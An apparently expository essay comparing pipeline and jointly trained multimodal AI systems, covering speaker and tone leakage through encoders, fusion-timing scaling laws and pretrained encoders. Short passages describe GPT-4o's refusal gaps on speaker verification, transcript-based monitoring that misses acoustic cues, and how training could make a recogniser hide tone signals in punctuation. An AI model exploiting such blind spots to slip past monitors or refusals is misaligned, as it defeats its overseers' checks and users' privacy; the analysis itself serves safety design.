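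Training an encoder to transcribe seems to remove some information about the speaker's identity. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) compared versions of a speech model and found that the speaker's identity became harder to recover in the later layers of the version tuned for transcription, but easier to recover in the untuned version and the version tuned to identify speakers. However, some information that a builder might want to exclude helps with transcription. For example, knowing a speaker's accent makes it easier to tell which vowel they meant, and *Beyond Transcription* (2025) reports that a probe on a larger Whisper encoder identified accents with 97.0% accuracy.

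The builder could try to narrow the channel by replacing each vector with the nearest entry in a fixed list and passing on only that entry's number. Zhou and colleagues tested this with HuBERT, a speech encoder that produces 50 vectors a second. With a list of 1,000 entries, a probe that only counted how often each entry appeared identified the speaker 84% to 96% of the time, depending on the layer. A list of 50 entries limits the channel to about 280 bits a second, close to the rate of plain text, but the probe still identified the speaker 38% to 60% of the time.

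The connector may not filter out what the encoder lets through either. Koduru and colleagues used recordings of the same sentences in seven speaking styles, including happy, sad and whispered. Probes on the later encoder layers of four models identified the style with 82% to 85% accuracy, compared with 14% for guessing. In the two Qwen models they also probed after the connector, accuracy was still 78% to 81%.

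The two models then behaved very differently. When asked to describe the tone of a recording, Qwen2-Audio gave the right style only 20% of the time, and only 1% of the time for whispering. Yet probes recovered the style with about 79% accuracy from every layer of its language model. The information is therefore present in the language model, and further training could teach Qwen2-Audio to use it. A builder who looked only at the answers might wrongly conclude that the model cannot detect tone.

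This is a serious weakness for the assistant. The pipeline prevents tone of voice from reaching the backbone, but the version with an encoder probably passes it on, so the builder would have to rely on the backbone not using it, or refusing to. In both versions, the separate synthesiser still prevents voice copying.

### OpenAI's voice systems

ChatGPT's first voice mode was a pipeline of three models, much like the first version of the assistant, with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 in the middle. Its replies took an average of 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4, according to OpenAI's *Hello GPT-4o* (2024). GPT-4 could not detect tone, multiple speakers or background noise, and it could not laugh, sing or express emotion through its voice.

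GPT-4o replaced the pipeline with a single network that OpenAI trained end to end on text, images and audio. It replied to speech in 0.32 seconds on average. Removing the handoffs accounts for only part of the improvement. The language model alone caused the 2.6-second difference between the two pipelines, and OpenAI says GPT-4o is also faster than GPT-4 Turbo on text.

The change also created risks that the pipeline had largely avoided. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that in rare cases during testing, the model unintentionally replied in a voice like the user's. The same network receives the user's voice and produces speech, so nothing in its structure separates the two. OpenAI responded by training the model on preset voices and adding a classifier that checks the output and stops it if the voice changes. In internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation.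 About 4% of its alarms in English were false, and some conversations ended unnecessarily.

GPT-4o might also identify people from their voices. OpenAI trained it to refuse requests to do this, but to answer when the words themselves reveal the speaker or come from a famous quotation. An early version refused 83% of the time when it should have, and the released version 98%. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse to guess traits such as a speaker's intelligence, and to hedge when asked about an accent. Its accuracy in handling these requests rose from 60% to 84%.

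In the terms used for the assistant, speaker identification went from disconnected to blocked. Blocking can leave gaps. *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* (2025) found that GPT-4o tended to refuse a speaker-verification task, which involves judging whether two recordings are of the same person, but answered an essentially identical task from another set of tests.

A transcript also helps with monitoring. A pipeline already produces one, and it contains everything the language model received. OpenAI monitors GPT-4o's conversations by transcribing the audio and running its existing text filter on the result, but the filter checks only the words, while the model also receives the sound of the voice. OpenAI saw some anecdotal evidence that background noise, echoes and interruptions weakened the model's safety behaviour, and a transcript would not necessarily show these conditions.

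OpenAI has since separated some of the work again. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026) describes a voice model that can listen and speak at the same time and passes harder questions to another model, initially GPT-5.5. Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that speech and delegated work run on separate paths, so a slow search cannot interrupt the conversation. A server also turns the overlapping speech into separate written messages for the parts of ChatGPT that expect them.

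This division helps control some capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) says that the voice models cannot execute code and have few tools of their own, which limits their cybersecurity risk, and that work they delegate is covered by the safeguards of the model that does it. But a single model still hears the user and produces the reply. OpenAI had testers try to make that model impersonate people and identify speakers, and the company keeps safeguards against imitating real voices.

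### How pipelines compare with speech models

Whether the assistant's builder gives up much by choosing a pipeline depends on how much the sound adds to the words. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, calls this the acoustic surplus of a task. With A for the audio, T for the transcript and Y for the correct answer, it is

ΔI = I(A;Y) − I(T;Y)

The data processing inequality implies that the surplus cannot be negative. When the surplus is close to zero, as it is for factual questions, a pipeline should be able to match a model that processes the audio directly.

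Many comparisons give the two systems different language models, so it is impossible to tell whether hearing or reasoning caused a difference in their results. Billa avoided this by pairing Whisper with the language model inside each of three open speech models. He also tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and two other pipelines. The tasks included classifying news, answering common-sense questions, and recognising emotion and sarcasm in television dialogue.

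Ultravox, one of the open models, behaved almost exactly like its matching pipeline on news. Their agreement was 0.93, where 0 means chance and 1 means identical answers, and when both were wrong they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. Qwen2-Audio differed more from its pipeline, but higher accuracy did not explain the difference. On the tasks where words were sufficient, Billa's pipelines matched or beat every open speech model, and they handled background chatter better. Gemini did slightly better than the strongest pipeline on two of these tasks in quiet conditions.

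More surprisingly, the strongest pipeline nearly matched Gemini on emotion, even though it saw only a transcript. It chose the right one of seven emotions 51.8% of the time, compared with 51.9% for Gemini. The open speech models scored between 30% and 44%. Nearly half the lines in this test are neutral, so none of the systems did especially well. Still, a backbone without access to the sound may be about as good at guessing emotion as one that has it. A pipeline would not be enough if the assistant's customers wanted no emotion inference at all, rather than just none from the voice.

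Gemini had a clearer lead on sarcasm, with 68.1% against 60.0%. But Billa could not pair Whisper with Gemini's own language model, so better reasoning may explain some of the gap. The study was also limited by its use of synthetic voices for tasks that needed only the words, and its speech models date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones may make better use of sound.

In speech translation, the result can also depend on the recogniser. *Hearing to Translate* (2025) notes that recent evaluation campaigns again found pipelines ahead of direct speech translation across several language pairs. But *Ti-Audio* (2026), a speech model for Tibetan dialects, beat the pipelines its developers compared it with. They attribute this to avoiding the transcription errors that a pipeline passes to its next model. Such errors are likely to be more common in languages with little training data, so a pipeline is a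 safer choice for an English assistant than for a Tibetan one.

### Why training the parts together weakens the boundary

Many developers start with separate parts and then train them together, as NVIDIA did. This usually improves the system, but it changes the information that passes between the parts.

Suppose the developer trains the system to produce a target text T from the encoder's vectors Z. Even a perfect backbone cannot reduce the average loss below H(T|Z), the uncertainty about T that remains once Z is known. Since H(T|Z) = H(T) − I(T;Z), the encoder can lower this minimum only by making Z more informative about T. The training algorithm does not distinguish between extra information about words and extra information about tone of voice.

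For example, the builder might train the assistant on meetings paired with human-written minutes. If some of the minutes record that Tom "reluctantly agreed", his tone helps to predict the word "reluctantly". Training will then favour an encoder that passes on his reluctance and a backbone that recognises it, since nothing in the loss penalises information that the builder wanted to keep out. The builder never asked for emotion inference and may not notice that the assistant has learned it.

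Freezing the encoder prevents further training from increasing I(Y;Z), but the connector and backbone can still learn to use more of what is already in Z. Freezing only the backbone does not give the same protection, because training can still change the encoder. DeepMind's Frozen and Stage 3 of Nemotron both adjusted an encoder by passing the error back through a frozen language model.

A boundary made of text is harder to weaken in this way, because the recogniser has to choose definite words and the usual training algorithm cannot trace an error back through that choice. A developer could get around this by using reinforcement learning to reward the recogniser whenever the final answer is good. The recogniser might then learn to signal tone through punctuation or unusual spelling. By the estimate above, the written characters take up about 120 bits a second but carry only about 15 bits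 of information, which leaves plenty of room for such signals.

Some evidence suggests that the training objective affects how models use tone. Koduru and colleagues compared Qwen2-Audio with Qwen2.5-Omni, which has a similar encoder and backbone but was also trained to generate speech. Qwen2.5-Omni described the speaking style correctly 54% of the time, compared with 20% for Qwen2-Audio, and recognised 94% of whispers. The researchers conclude that learning to speak led the model to keep information about style. However, their probes found style slightly harder to recover from the last layers of Qwen2.5-Omni than from those of Qwen2-Audio, so the objective may have affected how the model uses the information rather than how much it keeps. The models also differ in their connectors and language models, so the comparison cannot establish the cause.

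Once joint training changes a separately trained part, earlier tests of that part are no longer valid. A probe that found little speaker information in Nemotron's audio encoder after Stage 2 would not be reliable evidence about the encoder after Stages 3, 4 or 5, so the builder would have to repeat the test after Stage 5. The new result would still hold for the encoder after Stage 6, which freezes the audio encoder and its connector, but the backbone continues to change and might learn to use their output differently.

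## Measuring what separate training costs

Advocates of joint training claim that a network learns better when its modalities develop together. If they are right, training the workplace assistant's parts separately makes it less accurate, in addition to any loss from the narrow channel between the parts. Several research groups have trained families of models to measure such differences. Their experiments use images and text, so they are only indirect evidence about an assistant that works with speech.

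### What a fair comparison holds equal

One design may beat another simply because its developers used more computing power. Researchers count the computing power used in training in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications. For a transformer with N parameters that trains on D tokens, the total is roughly

C ≈ 6ND

Processing a token during training takes about two floating-point operations (FLOPs) per parameter, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with one billion parameters on 300 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOPs. Training a separate image encoder adds about six FLOPs per encoder parameter for each token the encoder processes.

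Both systems should also be trained on the same data. A pretrained image encoder has usually learned from an enormous collection of captioned pictures. If the jointly trained model is not trained on that collection, the modular system has the benefit of extra data, and the comparison cannot isolate the effect of separate training.

Deciding how to count the computing power already spent on reused parts is harder. An assistant's builder who downloads a trained language model uses no computing power to train it, but a comparison of the methods' overall efficiency should include that training. Both ways of counting are reasonable, and they can favour different designs.

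Reuse matters more when a builder needs several versions. Let P be the cost of training the parts, J the cost of joining them once, and T the cost of training a joint model that performs equally well. Then n versions cost P + nJ with separate parts and nT with joint training, so separate parts are cheaper when

P < n(T − J)

With invented values of 10 for P, 1 for J and 6 for T, both methods cost 12 for two versions, but for three versions separate parts cost 13 and joint training costs 18. The formula assumes that every version of the joint model needs its own training run. That would be true if the builder filtered the training data to withhold different capabilities from different customers, but not if the builder blocked capabilities in one set of weights, as Anthropic and OpenAI do.

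### Predicting loss from size and data

Comparing one pair of models can mislead, because a design that does better at a small size may do worse at a large one. Researchers therefore train many models of different sizes on different amounts of data and fit a formula to the results, which they call a scaling law. A common form is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the validation loss, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict every next word. A/N^α is the extra loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss due to limited data. Researchers fit E, A, B, α and β to the losses they measured.

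Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, obtained α = 0.301 and β = 0.335 for networks that learn from images and text together. With these values, doubling the number of parameters reduces the size term by about 19%, and doubling the data reduces the data term by about 21%.

The formula also shows how to divide a fixed amount of computing power between size and data. Substituting D = C/6N and minimising L gives the condition αA/N^α = βB/D^β, from which it follows that

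N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

The best model size grows in proportion to computing power raised to the power 0.53, and the best number of training tokens to computing power raised to the power 0.47. With ten times the computing power, the best model is about 3.4 times as large and is trained on about three times as many tokens. The best balance between model size and tokens differs between designs, so a fair comparison uses the best balance for each design.

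### Early and late fusion from scratch

Shukor and colleagues, mostly at Apple, trained 457 models to compare architectures and mixtures of training data. In their early-fusion models, the modalities mix from the first layer. A single linear layer converts squares of pixels into vectors, and one transformer processes these alongside the text. In their late-fusion models, a separate image encoder processes the picture first. The standard training mixture was 45% captioned images, 45% web documents with interleaved text and pictures, and 10% plain text.

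The two designs improved at almost the same rate as computing power (C) increased. Loss fell in proportion to C^−0.0492 for early fusion and C^−0.0494 for late fusion, so ten times the computing power reduces the loss by about 11% with either design. The exponents are so small because they describe the whole loss, including E. Early fusion did slightly better in small models, but the difference shrank as the models grew.

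The fitted values of α were also close, at 0.301 for early fusion and 0.290 for late fusion. When the researchers refitted the law to random resamples of their runs, α varied with a standard deviation of about 0.10, which is far larger than the gap between the designs.

Early fusion had clearer advantages in efficiency. For the same computing power, the best early-fusion model has fewer parameters and trains on more tokens, so it takes less computation to run after training. Each tenfold increase in computing power raises the best ratio of parameters to tokens by about 13% for early fusion and 19% for late fusion, so the difference in size grows. Early fusion also trained faster and used less memory.

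These savings might be smaller for a system that has to read fine print. Shukor and colleagues used images of only 224 by 224 pixels, and higher resolutions produce many more image tokens. Designs with an encoder have established ways to merge those tokens, but the researchers say early fusion may need other methods.

The researchers also fine-tuned one 1.5-billion-parameter model of each design and tested both on questions about images. Early fusion averaged 47.6% across five tests and late fusion 46.8%. Nearly all of the difference came from two tests. On TextVQA, which requires reading text in pictures, early fusion scored 28.1% and late fusion 25.8%. On OKVQA, which requires outside knowledge, the scores were 52.1% and 50.1%. Late fusion was marginally ahead on two of the other three tests. With only one model of each design, the 0.8-point difference in averages is weak evidence that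 either is better.

However, Shukor and colleagues trained the late-fusion models' image encoder and language model together, from scratch, on the same data as the early-fusion models. The comparison therefore tests the architecture, not how much performance is lost by training the parts separately. It suggests that a builder can keep the image encoder as a distinct, detachable part without losing much performance. But because the parts train together, nothing limits what the encoder learns to pass to the language model.

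### Starting from a finished language model

A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to testing separate training. Shukor and colleagues took DCLM-1B, a language model that had already trained on more than two trillion tokens of text, and continued its training on multimodal data. They compared it with a model that started from random parameters.

The model with the head start was better at first, but the other model reached a similar loss on captions after fewer than 100 billion multimodal tokens. The researchers estimate that it might need up to a trillion tokens to do the same on interleaved documents and plain text, which is more than the 400 billion used in the longest runs of their main comparison.

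Whether this favours joint training depends on whether the compute used to train DCLM-1B is counted. By the formula above, training a billion parameters on two trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²² FLOPs. Training a model of that size on 100 billion multimodal tokens takes 6 × 10²⁰, a twentieth as much, and training it on a trillion takes half as much. If a developer would have to train the language model first, starting from scratch on multimodal data looks more efficient, as the researchers conclude. A developer who can download the language model gets the head start without doing that training, and the head start lasts a long time on text.

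The assistant's builder is in the second position and needs the backbone to handle text well, since it has to write minutes and answer questions. For that builder, this experiment supports reusing a finished model. However, it does not test a fully modular system, because the researchers kept training the language model's parameters instead of freezing them.

### Introducing images early or late

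Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, asked when training should start to include images. They call it "early fusion" when images are present from the first training step and "late fusion" when the language model trains on text alone first. Both use the same architecture, a pretrained SigLIP2 image encoder connected to a language model similar to Google's Gemma 3.

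In their main experiment, the researchers fixed the total at about 56 billion training tokens, roughly 25 billion from captioned images and 31 billion from text, and varied only the order. If training starts with text alone, less text remains to mix with the captioned images, so the images and their captions make up a larger share of the remaining data. In the most extreme schedule, the model trains on all the text first and then only on captioned images.

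To predict the results, they added a term to the usual scaling law:

L = L₀ + A/D_base^α + σ · B₀ · ρ(R) · Φ

The first two terms resemble the earlier law for a model of fixed size. D_base is the amount of training data, with tokens of the other kind counted at a different rate. The last term describes the shift that occurs when captions enter the mixture. For text loss σ is +1, so the shift makes the loss worse, and for caption loss it is −1. B₀ sets the size of the shift. R is the share of captions in the mixed phase, and

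ρ(R) = kR / (kR + 1 − R)

This rises from zero without captions to one without text, and k determines how quickly captions pull the model away from text. Φ starts at zero and approaches one as the mixed phase continues. If D_mix is the length of that phase,

Φ = 1 − (1 + (kR + 1 − R) · D_mix/τ)^(−β)

where τ and β are fitted constants. With a fixed budget, D_base is the same for every schedule, so any difference must come from the shift.

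For text loss in the 300-million-parameter model, the fitted B₀ is 0.741 and k is 0.105. If the captions are present from the start, R is 0.447 and the shift is about 0.06 nats. If the model first trains on 24 billion tokens of text, R rises to 0.782 and the shift to about 0.19 nats. The formula therefore predicts that delaying the captions increases text loss by 0.13 nats, and the measured increase was 0.125. The formula is less accurate for captions. It predicts an improvement of about 0.13 nats, but the measured improvement was 0.10.

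Liew and colleagues ran the experiment with models of about 300 million and one billion parameters. These are five of the schedules, with losses in nats:

| Text-only tokens at the start | Caption share afterwards | Caption loss, 300M | Text loss, 300M | Caption loss, 1B | Text loss, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 1.149 | 3.410 | 0.966 | 3.026 |
| 4 billion | 48% | 1.142 | 3.419 | 0.960 | 3.036 |
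| 16 billion | 63% | 1.098 | 3.457 | 0.930 | 3.079 |
| 24 billion | 78% | 1.049 | 3.534 | 0.903 | 3.159 |
| 32 billion | 100% | 0.990 | 6.314 | 0.871 | 5.854 |

The schedule that ends with captions alone ruins the language model. At 300 million parameters, text loss is 2.9 nats higher than with early fusion, so the typical probability of the correct token is about 18 times lower. Developers know to avoid this, and the researchers excluded such extreme mixtures when fitting the law for text.

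The schedule that starts with 24 billion tokens of text is a more realistic form of late fusion. Compared with early fusion, it increases text loss by about the same amount in both models, 0.125 nats in the smaller and 0.133 in the larger, which reduces the typical probability of the correct token by about 12%. It also lowers caption loss, but by less in the larger model (0.063 nats) than in the smaller one (0.100 nats).

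In tests of the models' abilities, the delay's harm to language was clearer than its benefit to vision. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, the larger model scored 48.6% with early fusion and 45.7% with the 24-billion-token delay. Models at this stage have not yet learned to follow instructions, so the researchers tested vision by turning each question and possible answer into a statement and checking which statement the model gave the highest probability. On MME, a set of yes-or-no questions about images, the larger model scored 70.6% with early fusion and 70.9% with the delay. Across both sizes and all the vision tests, lower caption loss did not reliably lead to better answers. The researchers suggest that answering questions about a picture also takes language ability, which the delay weakens.

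The table probably overstates the loss of text performance in practice, because these runs kept the learning rate constant, whereas developers usually lower it towards the end of training. Liew and colleagues found that lowering it recovers a substantial part of the text performance lost when text is scarce, but does not change which schedule does better.

### Why the text penalty does not carry over to a frozen backbone

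All of these schedules use a pretrained encoder, so none is fully joint training from scratch. Once the researchers add captions, they train every parameter, including the backbone's. Text loss rises because training on captions changes parameters that the model also uses for text.

That cannot happen in a system with a frozen backbone, such as BLIP-2, so the penalty in the table does not necessarily apply to every modular design.

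The fitted law even suggests that freezing could be slightly better for text than early fusion. If the 300-million-parameter model trained only on the 31 billion tokens of text and then stayed frozen, the law gives a text loss of

3.243 + 0.136 ≈ 3.38 nats

compared with the 3.41 that Liew and colleagues measured for early fusion. This is a calculation from their published constants, and nobody trained such a model in the experiment. It also leaves out vision. With a frozen backbone, only the encoder and connector could adapt to the captions, so caption loss would probably be higher than in any row of the table, and the study gives no way to estimate by how much.

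### Extrapolating the caption gap

The caption gap matters for large systems because Liew and colleagues recommend early fusion partly on the grounds that late fusion's advantage fades. They extended the law to models of different sizes N by multiplying the shift by N^−γ. For text, γ was 0.02, so size makes almost no difference. For captions, γ was 0.5, so the shift should halve each time the model's size quadruples.

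The timing experiment allows a rough check. Between the earliest and latest schedules, the gap in caption loss was 0.159 nats at 300 million parameters and 0.095 at one billion. Starting from the first figure, the law predicts

0.159 × √(0.3/1) ≈ 0.087

The measured gap shrank a little less than that. The sizes in the models' names are also rounded. With the exact sizes, 272 million and 1,118 million parameters, the prediction is 0.078, which is further from the measured result. These two measurements alone would give a γ of about 0.4.

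For a model with ten billion parameters, the law gives

0.095 × √(1/10) ≈ 0.030

or about 0.04 if the slower decline continues. Either would be a small advantage. But the timing experiment stopped at one billion parameters and the rest of the study at 3.5 billion, so this extrapolation goes well beyond the tested sizes.

A small gap in nats can also take a lot of data to close. The researchers estimate that early fusion would have needed about 39 billion extra caption tokens to match late fusion's caption loss in the smaller model, and about 23 billion in the larger one. The larger model would have needed nearly twice its budget of 25 billion. If captioned images are scarce, needing that much more data is a substantial drawback, at least for a developer whose product depends on caption loss itself.

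### Kimi K2.5

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, ran a similar comparison before training a much larger model. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports the scores of three schedules with the same total amounts of text and visual data:

| Visual data begins after | Visual share from then on | Vision knowledge | Vision reasoning | Reading text in images | Text knowledge | Text reasoning | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
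| 0% of training | 10% | 25.8 | 43.8 | 65.7 | 45.5 | 58.5 | 24.8 |
| 50% of training | 20% | 25.0 | 40.7 | 64.1 | 43.9 | 58.6 | 24.0 |
| 80% of training | 50% | 24.2 | 39.0 | 61.5 | 43.1 | 57.8 | 24.0 |

Including images from the start of training gave the best result in five of the six categories and came within 0.1 points of the best in the sixth. The largest gains were in vision, where it scored 4.8 points higher in reasoning than the schedule that added images latest. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) also found that early mixing leads to stronger visual learning.

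These findings seem to conflict with the lower caption loss that Liew and colleagues got from late fusion. Part of the explanation may be that the studies measured different things, since predicting a caption is different from reasoning about a picture. Liew's vision tests showed no consistent benefit from late fusion. The models and data also differed, so the Kimi results support early mixing in a setting closer to a commercial developer's, but they don't show that it always improves vision.

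Moonshot describes its released model, Kimi K2.5, as natively multimodal, but built it from separately trained parts. The language model, Kimi K2, had already trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, and the vision encoder started from an existing one called SigLIP. After training the encoder on its own, Moonshot trained the parts together on about 15 trillion more tokens. Roughly half the training was therefore over before the language model was trained on images, as in the middle row of the table. The company's experiment favours joint training from the start, but Moonshot reused existing parts, presumably because discarding a trillion-parameter language model would have been very expensive.

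### Training without a pretrained image encoder

Pretraining an encoder separately might also improve performance, since the rest of the system receives useful image vectors from the beginning. In *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) measured this benefit by training two families of models in 11 sizes, with up to 2.4 billion active parameters per token. For one family, they used a pretrained SigLIP 2 encoder with about 400 million parameters and continued to train it with the language model. For the other, they fed squares of pixels straight into the language model through a small projection. Both families received the same images, represented by the same number of tokens, and trained on equal parts text and multimodal data.

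The two designs performed almost equally well on text. The version without an encoder needed about 2% more computation to reach the same loss. *More Than Seeing* (2026) likewise found, in models without a pretrained encoder, that the visual content of the training data had almost no effect on text loss.

On multimodal data, the pretrained encoder helped at every size tested. At the largest budget, 10²¹ FLOPs, the version without one needed about 1.6 times as much computing power to match it. Developers often train a smaller model on more data than is optimal for its size, because smaller models cost less to run. When the researchers allowed for five times the optimal data, the ratio rose to about 1.9.

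The disadvantage shrank with scale, however. Chen and colleagues fitted the best achievable loss at each budget with

L = E + K/C^γ

and found γ = 0.378 without the encoder and 0.300 with it. If those trends continue, the two designs will be equal at about 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, or 1.2 × 10²² with five times the optimal data. The researchers estimate that Kimi K2.5's pretraining used about 10²⁵, so a large developer would be far beyond the crossover.

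The crossover is still a prediction, at about six times the largest multimodal budget the researchers measured. They checked their method by predicting results at 2.5 times the budget used for fitting, and the errors were at most about 2%. That is encouraging, but it is a smaller extrapolation. The prediction also assumes that both designs approach the same minimum loss and that the encoder stays the same size while the language model grows. A developer could enlarge the encoder too, which might delay or prevent the crossover.

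The comparison also depends on how the researchers count computing power. The main analysis counts only the language model's operations. Including the encoder's operations during these runs favors the design without an encoder, and the crossover would then come no later than 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, but the difference in γ shrinks from 0.078 to 0.016. Neither count appears to include the original pretraining of SigLIP 2. That pretraining also used pictures that the other family never saw, so extra data could explain some of the encoder design's advantage.

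The crossover varied by subject. The researchers expect models without an encoder to catch up first on science and mathematics questions, which consist largely of text and simple diagrams, and much later on captions, screenshots and reading text in images. Reading the price card from the market stall is one of these later tasks, so a builder making a reading aid on a limited budget would have good reason to use a pretrained encoder.

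The experiment also shows that when a developer leaves out the encoder, the language model's layers nearest the input learn to process pixels themselves. At first, the model mostly ignored the image tokens. Then its multimodal loss dropped sharply, and in one layer of a model with eight billion total parameters, the share of attention going to image tokens rose from 0.22 to 0.65.

### What a direct test would need

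These studies favour different designs because they vary different things. Moonshot's comparison and Liew's results on text support mixing modalities early. Chen's results support using a pretrained encoder at the budgets tested, and the DCLM-1B experiment supports reusing a language model that someone else has paid to train. In Shukor's main comparison, neither design performs much better than the other.

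In all of these experiments, the researchers train the backbone on multimodal data. They don't test the kind of system that gives a builder the most control, in which the encoder and backbone stay frozen and only the connector is trained. The experiments therefore don't measure how much worse such a system performs than a jointly trained one.

A direct test would compare three systems with the same architecture. For the frozen system, researchers would pretrain the encoder and backbone separately, then train only the connector. For the fine-tuned system, they would start from the same pretrained parts but train them together. For the native system, they would train everything together from random parameters. The performance gap between the frozen and fine-tuned systems would show how much is lost by freezing the parts, and the gap between the fine-tuned and native systems would show how much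 is lost by starting with separate training.

All three systems would have to learn from the same text and images, including the images used to pretrain the encoder. The researchers would report the total computation twice, once with the pretraining of the parts and once without it. They would need to train each system at several sizes to fit a scaling law, and repeat the runs at some sizes to measure how much results vary by chance. They should also lower the learning rate at the end of training, as developers do, and fine-tune each system before testing it.

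For the assistant, the researchers would replace the images with speech and measure performance on the tasks in its capability profile, such as transcribing a meeting and answering questions about it. An average over all audio tasks could mislead the builder, because recognising emotion or identifying speakers would raise a system's score. A frozen system that scored worse only on those tasks would be no worse for this builder.

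A large developer would have enough computing power to run such a test. Training a model with one billion parameters on 56 billion tokens takes about 3.4 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, so a hundred such runs would use less than 1% of the computing power that Chen and colleagues estimate for Kimi K2.5.

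## Whether training on several modalities together improves each of them

Scaling comparisons show which design performs better, but not why. Advocates of joint training credit shared representations, such as a single representation of a dog for its picture, bark and name. If they are right, training on one modality should make a network better at the others. But some evidence suggests that separately trained networks also come to represent things in similar ways. If so, a builder could connect them after training and get much of the same benefit.

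### How researchers detect a shared representation

A network has a shared representation of a concept if it encodes that concept in much the same way across modalities. Ideally, a photograph of a dog and the word "dog" would produce the same vector at some layer, but researchers usually look for weaker signs of sharing.

The most practical sign that joint training helps is transfer, which researchers test for by adding training data in one modality and checking whether performance in another improves. Transfer shows that the extra data was useful, but not that a shared representation was the reason.

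Researchers can also compare distances. They run N photographs through one network and the N matching captions through another, and scale every vector to length one. If v(i) is the vector for photograph i, the similarity between photographs i and j is

S(i,j) = v(i)·v(j)

The captions give a second table of the same size, and the researchers check how well the two tables agree. The comparison works even if the two networks use vectors of different lengths.

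A stricter test looks for a simple map from one network's vectors to the other's. Researchers fit a single matrix W by minimising

Σᵢ ‖W v(i) − t(i)‖²

where t(i) is the vector for caption i. They then have to test W on new pairs. If image vectors contain 1,000 numbers, some matrix will send any 1,000 linearly independent image vectors exactly to any 1,000 text vectors, even if the captions are in the wrong order.

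### A theorem in favour of more modalities

Huang, Du and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Multi-modal Learning Better than Single (Provably)*, studied systems that first map their inputs to a representation and then use it for a task. Let g be the first step, h the second, and r the average loss on new data. If g* and h* are the true functions, the quality of a learned representation g is

η(g) = min over h of [r(h∘g) − r(h*∘g*)]

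This is the loss that remains even with the best possible second step, so lower is better. From a bound on η, the researchers derive a rule for when to add modalities. Suppose a system could use a large set of modalities, M, or only some of them, N. It should use the larger set if

(training loss with N) − (training loss with M) ≥ √(c(M)/m) − √(c(N)/m)

Here m is the number of training examples and c measures how flexible the model is. The left side is the improvement in fit from the extra modalities, and the right side is the added risk of overfitting. With 100 times as many examples, that risk is a tenth as large.

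The theorem assumes a smooth, bounded loss and a family of models that includes the true functions. A model with more modalities must also be able to imitate one with fewer by ignoring some inputs. The most important assumption is that training finds the best fit to the data. Even then, the rule compares upper bounds. The researchers prove only for a special case, where both steps are linear, that an extra modality never makes the representation worse.

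In one test, recordings of actors were classified by emotion, with six emotions to choose from. Text alone gave 49.9% accuracy. Adding either audio or video raised this to between 51% and 53%, and using all three gave 53.9%. With 1% of the training data, accuracy was 45.6% for text and 46.4% for all three, a gap much smaller than the variation between runs.

This is good evidence for giving a system more inputs, but a modular system can have the same inputs. In the experiment, each modality had its own encoder. The theorem also doesn't show that training on pictures improves a model's handling of text alone, which advocates of joint training need to show.

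### How one modality can crowd out another

A second theorem concerns what a network learns in training. *Modality Competition* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) analyses a small network that sorts examples into K categories using two modalities. Each modality has a one-layer encoder, and the network adds the encoders' outputs. In most examples, either modality alone is enough to identify the category. The first modality's signal is too weak in a small fraction μ₁ of examples, and the second's is too weak in a small fraction μ₂.

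The researchers assume that gradient descent trains both encoders from random starting values. Let Γ measure how well an encoder's best neuron matches the feature that identifies a category. Early in training, Γ changes roughly as follows:

Γ(new) ≈ Γ + ηA · Γ^(q−1)

Here η is the learning rate, A is roughly constant and q is at least 3. Since the increase depends on a power of Γ, a small lead grows. Suppose that q is 4, A is the same for both encoders, and Γ starts at 0.11 for one encoder and 0.10 for the other. When the first encoder's Γ reaches 1, it is about four times the other's. The first encoder can then classify most of the training examples by itself, which leaves little error to drive learning in the other.

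If p₁ and p₂ are the chances that each modality wins this race for a given category, the network's error on new examples is about

p₁μ₁ + p₂μ₂

Trained alone, each encoder would have an error of about μ₁ or μ₂, so the joint network's error can't be lower than the smaller of the two. For example, if μ₁ is 2%, μ₂ is 10%, and the joint network learns the first modality 70% of the time and the second otherwise, its average error is 4.4%, compared with 2% for a network using only the first modality.

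Huang and colleagues saw similar behaviour in networks they trained to classify products from pictures and text. For some categories, such as fabric, the image encoder from the joint network scored zero when they tested it alone, although a network trained only on images could recognise them.

The two theorems are compatible because the first assumes that training succeeds. The later *A Theory of Multimodal Learning* (2023) also analyses a learner that minimises training error. The competition result describes a real obstacle, but in a very simple setting where both modalities predict the same label. A model that has to generate text and images gets a separate error signal for each, so training still pushes it to learn about images even when it does well on text. The result is more relevant to models that only produce text, because they can often guess an answer about a picture from the question.

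Larger models show a related problem when image data is added late in training. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, researchers at Meta and the University of Oxford started with language models that had trained on 0 to 800 billion tokens of text, then trained each on another 200 billion tokens of text and image data. The longer a model had trained on text, the less attention it paid to the image tokens when answering. The layers reserved for images also produced weaker outputs, even though they started from random values in every run. The researchers call this "vision laziness". Here the text pathway dominates because it was trained first, rather than by chance.

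### The scale at which competition gives way

Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, measured competition in generative models. They converted text, speech, images, code and chemical structures into tokens and trained transformers to predict them. For seven pairs of data types, they trained on equal numbers of tokens from each and fitted the formula

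L(N, Dᵢ, Dⱼ) = [L(N, Dᵢ) + L(N, Dⱼ)]/2 − C + A/N^α + B/(Dᵢ + Dⱼ)^β

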